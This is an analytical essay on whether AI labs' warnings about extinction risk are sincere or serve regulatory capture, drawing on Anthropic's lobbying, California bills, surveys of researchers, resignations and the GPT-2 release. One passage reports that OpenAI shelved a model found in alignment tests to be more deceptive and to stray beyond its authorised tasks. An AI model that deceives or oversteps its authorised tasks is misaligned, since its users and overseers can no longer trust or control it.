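Officials who want rules quickly need help from people who understand the technology, many of whom work at the labs. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has said policymakers wanted to see what the company's ideas would look like as a bill. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a report that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing an AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If that is right, Anthropic has real influence over AI legislation, whatever position it took on the bill.

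The last step is that the rules hurt competitors more than they hurt the companies that helped write them. Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed, because a company needs roughly the same lawyers, tests and paperwork whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The figures below are invented and assume that both labs keep 15% of their revenue as profit and that the law costs each $10 million a year.

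| | Large lab | Small lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the law | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million |
| Cost of the law as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Result after the law | $1.49 billion profit | $2.5 million loss |

The small lab may have to close, but the large lab would still lose money from the law. Even if it picked up all of the small lab's customers, it would earn an extra $7.5 million, less than the $10 million it spent on compliance. It would profit only if the law drove out at least two such rivals. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, as some real laws largely do, the small lab would pay nothing and the large lab would lose the full $10 million.

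Developers that let anyone download their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) often earn little from those models, so they have less revenue to cover the fixed cost of complying with regulation. They may also be unable to carry out some duties. For example, they can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded, as a lab could with a model it runs on its own servers.

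### The accusers

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and runs DeepLearning.AI, has made the complaint in defence of open models. He told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He later wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom* that companies training large models "have pushed governments to place large regulatory burdens on competitors". He concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he therefore prefers to argue about a policy's effects.

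In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of AI.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson questioned the timing of Anthropic's report on self-improving AI in June 2026, the same month the company published a plan for federal legislation. The timing is consistent with a lobbying campaign, but also with Anthropic believing the danger is real and wanting Congress to deal with it.

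### Two California bills

Labs had an early chance to ask for heavy rules in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly all small developers. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, and the state could have sued those that broke the law. They would also have needed what IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls a "kill switch". Legislators limited that duty to copies of a model under the developer's control, but developers of open models still worried about their liability for what others did with the weights.

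OpenAI opposed the bill, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement and suggested to the Senate in 2023 that the government license powerful models. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, including one that narrowed the state's power to act before a catastrophe. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

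This fits poorly with the theory that labs warn of extinction to get burdensome laws. The burden would have fallen on companies of their size, and most of them fought it. Anthropic's behaviour is harder to classify because it gave lukewarm support to a bill it had helped to soften.

California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Most of its duties apply only to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so they don't cover the typical start-up that Sacks was defending. Anthropic endorsed the law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, removing provisions on safety and liability.

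SB 53 required little new work from Anthropic because the company was already doing much of what the law demanded. Earlier that year, Amodei had pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety policies voluntarily, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. The extra work therefore fell mostly on large competitors that published less. This gave Anthropic a modest advantage over other big companies rather than over small ones.

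Amodei made that point while arguing against a proposal in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws for ten years. His opposition fits Sacks's theory, since a company that profits from state rules would want to keep them, but it also fits sincere concern about safety. The exemptions are more informative, because a company trying to burden start-ups has no obvious reason to support them. Amodei asked for them again in his January 2026 essay, where Lawfare notes that he repeatedly stressed that rules should spare smaller companies away from the frontier.

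### What Amodei proposed in 2026

By June, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. Under its proposal, a qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Labs would also have to protect their model weights from theft.

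The cost would fall on companies that can afford a frontier training run, including Anthropic. A start-up below the threshold would not need the tests. The plan would probably be harder on companies that release powerful models openly. Amodei wants regulators to be able to reverse a release as well as block it, which is feasible for a model on Anthropic's servers but not for one that people have already downloaded. Ng's complaint is therefore stronger here than Sacks's. It doesn't show that the rule is bad, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall may deserve stricter testing.

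Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and proposes slowing AI progress. Labs would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with China. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of regulatory capture. He also writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

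A critic could find that phrase suspicious, because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Such agreements hurt customers and spare companies the expense of competing. Amodei recognises that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. An agreement to slow down might well make AI safer, and it might also protect whichever companies were ahead when it began.

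In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research, and the speed limit would lengthen that wait to 60 to 90 days and apply it to every lab.

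That is roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed wait, and it would restrict the kind of research in which the company told investors it had an advantage. A lab with weak models would lose less by waiting, because those models are less useful for research. But a challenger hoping to catch up through a sudden burst of automated research would lose that chance. The speed limit is still the proposal that looks least like capture, because much of the burden would fall on the company asking for it.

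### The leaked bill

Between those two essays, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the company's June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Safety advocates thought the bill was much weaker than those proposals.

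They could make the comparison because Anthropic had published a detailed framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside the June essay. In it, the company opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something "at least as strong" as the framework. Details of the leaked text come from *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

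| | June proposals | Leaked bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private bodies that it authorises and inspects | Private bodies that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| How the government blocks a model | By finding unacceptable risk, in light of an outside assessment | By persuading a federal court that the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
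| State laws on frontier safety | Congress overrides them only with an equally strong federal law | Congress overrides several of them |

"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

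The bill would let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who described the policy shift after Mythos, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim credits the bill with good provisions on company security and ways to handle containment failures, but he judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that was already before Congress.

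The leaked bill would be a poor way to crush small rivals, because it targets frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train, and its audits would be cheap for companies of any size. It would mainly benefit the frontier labs as a group. They would face fewer state rules, and the government would find it hard to stop them from releasing a model.

Cimino replied that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that some of the company's ideas were too new to put into legal language. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, prints the reply and disputes most of it. Cimino had compared the court procedure to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answers that under workplace safety law a court can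 issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, whereas Anthropic's bill would leave a dangerous model running during the court proceedings.

Hashim explains the bill as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse a power to block models, and says they had already used one in an improvised way against Anthropic's model Fable 5, but he thinks the company put its business first. Both explanations may be partly true, and Anthropic's warnings could have been sincere under either.

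### What speaking out has cost

Anthropic's experience suggests that warnings do not reliably win favours from government. The White House's AI adviser attacked the company in public, and it warned investors about political backlash in its prospectus. It has also had to spend money on politics, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that a rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. Leading the Future's donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

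The Pentagon dealt Anthropic the most serious blow, but it is doubtful that warnings caused it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage or spy on American systems, and it threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

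Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for drawing public attention to the contract dispute, which would violate the company's right to free speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it filed its prospectus in October.

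The speech at issue in Lin's ruling was about a contract, not human extinction. Altman had signed the same extinction statement as Amodei, yet OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. The two companies had given similar warnings but differed on the terms on which they would work with the military. Officials who already resented Anthropic's warnings may have been quicker to punish it, but the dispute should not count as a penalty for warning about AI.

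Sacks's attack is better evidence because he was responding directly to a warning. It shows that safety messaging can make enemies for a company, but not that the company loses more than it gains. Companies also misjudge their own interests, so a warning that backfired could still have been issued for strategic reasons.

### Wanting strong alarm and weak rules

Defenders of the labs can point to the exemptions for small developers, the fight over SB 1047 and the hostility from Washington. Critics can reply that a company may want both loud warnings and a mild law, the combination Kayser-Bril saw in Brussels.

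A mild federal law can benefit a lab more than no law if it overrides stricter state ones. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that many AI companies want this because they would rather not comply with a patchwork of state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in June 2026 specified how federal law would override state law far more fully than it specified the tests, danger thresholds and assessors meant to provide safety. The leaked Anthropic bill also fits this pattern, and Hashim fears that passing it would prevent anything stronger.

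This version of the charge has better evidence than the claim that labs want to crush start-ups. But a critic who holds both versions can explain almost any position a lab takes, treating support for a strict law as an attempt to burden rivals and support for a lenient one as an attempt to spare itself. Evidence against the charge would be a lab supporting a rule that burdens it more than its competitors and requires something it isn't already doing. The 60-to-90-day speed limit may be such a rule, but Anthropic has so far proposed it only in an essay, and a proposal can change a lot when it is turned into legal text, as the company's October bill showed.

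The FRONTIER Act would also override state safety laws, and Hashim thinks the two bills do this in mostly similar ways. Bullock called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would be harmful overall unless Congress fixed its sweeping treatment of state laws. Wanting one national rule is therefore not by itself a sign of capture, and what would replace the state laws matters more.

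### Whether a sincere executive should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, says he believes that Amodei means what he writes, but thinks the argument about sincerity misses the point. He objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation at all, because commercial interests distort good intentions in predictable ways. He argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. He would rather see existing regulators get tougher, and cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

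Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, and he asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job there. An evaluator on a matching salary would depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are only in the building because the government requires it.

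Karpf is a little unfair to Amodei, who also wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory and had proposed in June that the state authorise and inspect the testers. And companies know things about their models that regulators need to hear. But Karpf's worry about pay looked well founded a month later, when the leaked bill turned out to let labs choose and pay self-certified evaluators.

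## Whether the people giving the warnings mean them

Karpf may be right that sincerity doesn't settle who should write the rules. But it matters to anyone deciding whether to take a warning seriously. Researchers at a frontier lab see new models before the public does, so their fear is some evidence of danger, but only if it is sincere.

If the warnings are purely marketing, they should have begun when there was a product to sell, and they should stop when they start to cost money. They should come mainly from people with a stake in the companies, and the companies should behave as if they didn't believe them. If the warnings are sincere, the opposite should be true on each point, though the last is less certain because many people don't act on their sincere beliefs.

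### Warnings from before there was a product

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the marketing theories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

His best evidence on timing is a 62-page record of a debate on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the dangers of superintelligence, and several others. OpenAI would not exist for another two years, and Amodei did not yet work in the technology industry.

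By July 2017 Amodei was working at OpenAI, which had no chatbot to sell. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety. According to Alexander, he also said he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* about presenting executives with a plan for a coalition of AI labs that might eventually work with an international body. In Hedley's recollection, Greg Brockman kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

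Hedley's plan is quite close to Amodei's September 2026 proposal to pace the frontier, so Amodei probably didn't invent the idea to help a share sale. The marketing theory's first prediction therefore fails for him. But someone can form a belief for good reasons and later find it useful. The early record also can't explain why the warnings are louder at some times. Alexander himself says that they have "recently crescendoed", and Rod Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks the timing of the September essay, with a share sale approaching, "was not subtle". Amodei could have believed in the danger since 2013 and still chosen to talk about it more when that helped Anthropic.

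### What researchers outside the labs think

To show that outsiders are worried too, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The 1,580 respondents had all published at top AI venues, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander says most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 10% or more. He also reports that 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

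The wording covers more than extinction. A researcher who expects machines to make all the important decisions while people live on in comfort could also give a high number. The 2023 survey asked what probability researchers put on future AI advances causing the same outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The 10% figure from 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that worry had doubled, because AI Impacts asks several versions of the question, and one of them already had a median of 10% in 2023.

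#### Who answered

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received answers from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question before the event, and their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure.

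AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some good reasons to think the bias in its own survey is much smaller. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have filled in a survey to promote a cause.

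In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was at least 5% among respondents in industry and among those in academia, so the concern wasn't confined to people working for companies. The overall median was the same in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016. The frontier labs had no chatbots on the market then, so their advertising can't have created the concern.

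#### A survey that found much less worry

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, got a very different picture by asking AI researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. They analysed 4,260 responses, collected in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk, while another 4% named alignment and control and 10.6% named malicious use. Hype was the main worry for 5.1%, a larger share than for existential risk. When asked to compare AI's benefits with its risks, 87% said the benefits were at least as great.

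Each group of researchers has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats its respondents as though they had special insight into the future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4% figure matches the number whose answers they analysed. AI Impacts' own 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is probably the fairer comparison.

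The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. But O'Donovan's survey undermines Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned". Amodei's published estimate of 10% to 25% is higher than the typical researcher's in 2023, and few researchers treat extinction as their main worry. Concern is common outside the companies but seems milder there. A pure marketing theory still doesn't explain why academics with nothing to sell put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10%.

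Opinion may also have changed since 2024. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Alexander also points to Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is not quite right, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023, though he then left to warn people full-time. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. This is also awkward for the marketing theory, because he would have a good reason to spread fear if it were a reliable way to raise money.

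### The people who left

Someone who resigns over the danger gives up a salary and often shares, which makes resigning a costly signal, like schooling in Spence's model. Alexander's clearest example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit.

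A resignation is good evidence that the person resigning is sincere. It is weaker evidence about colleagues who keep their jobs and shares, and who give most of the corporate warnings. The events of September 2026 are useful because they included warnings from both groups.

#### Five days in September

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and left the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that he had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares.

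Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. Most headlines left this out, according to State of AI.

Others soon gave similar warnings. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*,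 which calls for the industry to slow down. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

Some people suspected that Coxon's resignation was a stunt to promote the share sale. State of AI accepts that "doom talk has been good for Anthropic" but finds this theory implausible. Companies preparing to sell shares normally restrict what their staff say in public. No bank organising such a sale would want the head of alignment science to announce, a few weeks before the company met investors, that there was no plan. Such a stunt would be an example of the plot that Alexander calls "incredibly dumb".

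Amodei's essay is harder to judge. He published it four days after the resignation, when the subject was already in the news, and he presented Anthropic as a company with a solution. The essay could have been damage control, a chance to say something he had long believed, or both.

Coxon also described executives as sounding more frightened in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if their fear were a performance. This bears on their sincerity more directly than his resignation does. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things for the press "to sound sensible", but that "I hear the same people express fear". This is one person's account, and he didn't name the people he had heard. But he had worked at both companies and was accusing them of recklessness, so he had little reason to flatter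 them.

### Whether the warnings stopped when they became expensive

State of AI argues that for five years existential risk was "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, because the subject set the company apart from its rivals and had almost no downside. It expected the legal liability attached to a prospectus to make Anthropic describe the danger in milder terms, such as damage to its reputation or new regulation. The company named existential risk outright there, but this is only slight evidence of sincerity, because leaving the subject out would have carried legal risk.

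Anthropic had already suffered from government export controls on its own models when Amodei called for a slowdown. Trent reports that LeCun joked, after the controls were imposed, that the company's fear-mongering had finally paid off. Whether or not the warnings caused the controls, a company that was frightening officials only for profit might have toned down its warnings in response.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. The original version was best known for a costly commitment to pause if the precautions fell behind, which Anthropic dropped in version 3.0 in February 2026. Its stated reason, as Trent summarises it, was that if it slowed down alone, less careful labs would take the lead and the world would be less safe.

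This is roughly what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. The pause might one day have cost Anthropic a lot of money, and the company dropped it while continuing to issue warnings, which are cheaper. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, takes the change as proof that safety was always a sales technique. She says that Anthropic had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety", gave it up when it no longer served the company's interests, and wanted to show it was "open for business". But if Khlaaf is right that caution had become bad for business, Anthropic's later appeals for caution are harder to explain as marketing.

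### What the companies did

The abandoned promise is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because a sincere company might also have abandoned it. Anthropic's leaders say they believe that someone will build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, and that it should be someone careful. People who believe that will keep racing, as will people who care only about money. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is sincere. The reader also thinks a sincere lab under this much pressure would drop the promise 60% of the time, and an insincere one 90% of the time. Learning that Anthropic dropped it should lower the reader's estimate to 40%.

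The same difficulty affects the most embarrassing report of the autumn. On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for restraint, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026) relied on three unnamed sources and described an option the company was weighing, not a decision. Amodei had also asked for labs to slow down together, with help from governments, and had not promised to stop releasing models in the meantime. Still, the report suggests that competition and the coming share sale were influencing when Anthropic released models, as Coxon had complained.

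OpenAI provided an example in the other direction. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a finished product, at least for a while, though it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But a company that cared only about sales might also hold back such a model, because few businesses want software that deceives them. A lab would show its sincerity more clearly by withholding a model that customers would have been happy with.

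Anthropic's six-week delay in November might be closer to that, though it is hard to say how much the delay cost. The company has also said it will admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do. Unlike an essay, an outside evaluation could reveal something the company would prefer to hide. Even Trent, who thinks existential risk is Anthropic's real marketing department, does not object to admitting evaluators.

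People who share Anthropic's fears have become some of its harsher critics. When the company announced the November delay, Nolan noted that it faced "mounting criticism from the AI safety community it once counted as its closest ally". One critic, Mowshowitz (2026), calls it "a frustrating company" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credits it with bold stands, some of them at substantial sacrifice, and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still thinks inadequate, but he finds other actions, such as its leaked bill, deeply disappointing. These critics mostly complain that Anthropic does too little about a danger it really believes in. They would normally be the most receptive audience for a company advertising its caution, and their reaction suggests that warnings alone don't keep them loyal.

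### A charge that accepts the speakers' sincerity

A more sophisticated critic can accept nearly all of Alexander's evidence and agree that the people giving the warnings mean them, but argue that these people are prominent because their beliefs suit the AI business. On this view, companies hire them, investors fund them and journalists quote them, while equally sincere people with less convenient beliefs stay obscure.

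The belief that AI is dangerous can suit an AI company because it can be a reason to build AI. Someone who thinks AI might kill everybody may decide that nobody should build it, or that careful people should build it before careless people do. A lab can employ only people willing to help build it, and investors can make money only from those people.

Suppose 100 researchers are equally frightened of advanced AI. Half want to build it carefully and half want nobody to build it. The labs hire 40 of the 50 who want to build it, and reporters quote each lab researcher five times as often as each researcher outside the labs. For every 200 quotations from lab researchers, there are then 60 from the others, including 10 from people who also want to build it. So 210 of the 260 quotations, or 81%, come from people who want to build advanced AI, although only half of the researchers do. Nobody has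 lied or changed their mind, but a newspaper reader would think that most worried experts want to build it.

Alexander's own history of OpenAI gives some support to this argument. He describes a struggle between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction, which Brockman usually won. If so, employees could worry about catastrophe as long as their worries didn't interfere with the business. Amodei left and co-founded Anthropic, where the same worries became part of the brand. State of AI says that Anthropic deliberately recruits people who take extinction seriously, so their sincerity is an asset to the company. It is also a risk, because such people sometimes act on their beliefs, as Coxon did.

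Money can also influence which kinds of safety work get done. An essay published by Reboot argues that much of what researchers call alignment is the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". A technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions reduces one kind of danger and also makes the chatbot easier to sell. So even if all the researchers are sincere, a lab has more commercial reason to fund this research than work that would most likely lead to advice against releasing a model.

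Allies outside the companies may have helped too. *What just happened?*, an essay about the AI safety community, describes people who accepted arguments about how to make advanced AI go well while "almost never calling out misuse of those arguments". It says the community rarely criticised AI companies until recently. If so, the companies could present themselves for years as the responsible builders with little challenge from the people best placed to object.

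The charge that the industry selects for people who sincerely hold these worries is more plausible than the claim that the warnings are a performance. It can explain why worried people who want to build AI are so prominent, but it can't easily explain why academics reported similar worries in 2016, when the industry had much less reason to promote them. Selection can also favor people who aren't worried, since a company can just as easily find investors who like to hear that AI is safe. And selecting people for a belief doesn't show that the belief is wrong.

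### Evidence that could test it

Sincerity can't count against this argument, so testing it requires other evidence. A researcher could collect blog posts, papers and interviews from before lab employees were hired, and record how dangerous they thought AI was and what they wanted done about it. If labs select people with convenient beliefs, most recruits should already have favoured building AI carefully. If recruits instead changed their minds after they received shares, the explanation would be closer to self-deception. The 2013 debate shows that such records exist for at least some of the key people.

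Another test would be to compare the careers of lab employees who had similar seniority and thought the danger equally great, but disagreed over whether to release models or hold them back. If those who argued for holding models back were promoted less often or left sooner, that would be good evidence of selection. Counting resignations alone wouldn't be enough, because people who want to stop AI might leave a lab even if it treated them well.

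Someone could test whether the companies adjust how often they warn by counting their warnings each month and comparing the totals with the dates of funding rounds, product launches and votes on legislation. The count should include warnings from academics as a comparison, since a frightening new result might prompt everyone to speak at once. If only the companies warned more often before they raised money, Trent's suspicion about timing would look much stronger.

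Private documents would be the best check on Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened than they let on. Lawsuits sometimes make internal messages public. Messages in which executives laughed about the risks they described in public would badly damage Alexander's case, while messages in which they sounded more alarmed than in their press releases would support it.

Anthropic's public listing may also test whether its warnings are sincere. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports critics' view that having public shareholders will test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Hubinger's statement that there was no plan was less convenient for Anthropic than a general warning about powerful AI. If employees stop making such statements while executives keep publishing essays about the danger, that would suggest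 the company tolerates only the warnings that suit it.

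## How two withheld models turned out: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Sincere people can still be wrong about a danger, so it helps to check what happened after earlier warnings. Most are too vague to check or concern a future that hasn't arrived, but two are more specific. In February 2019 OpenAI held back a text generator called GPT-2, and in April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding ways to break into software. Some of the same people were behind both decisions. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark wrote OpenAI's announcement with four others, and all three later helped found Anthropic.

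### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early large language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, but usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

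OpenAI worried that people would use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It therefore withheld the full model, training data and training code, but published a technical paper and a version with 8% of the parameters. It also let a few news outlets try a demonstration.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment. It wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss it again in six months. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped only to gain some time. This was more tentative than the popular account, in which OpenAI declared GPT-2 too dangerous ever to release. That account has some basis, though, because OpenAI gave no date for releasing the full model and did not promise to release it at all.

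### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February 2019. In May, it adopted a plan for gradual release and published a version with 355 million parameters. A version with 774 million followed in August, and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave the larger versions to outside researchers to study.

Researchers found that GPT-2 could do much of what OpenAI had feared. A team at Cornell University showed people news articles written by the model, and 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI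 built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

But few people seem to have used GPT-2 for these purposes. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, though it conceded that it couldn't know about every threat. OpenAI also went ahead because the full model's writing was only slightly more credible to readers than that of the next largest version. They gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version.

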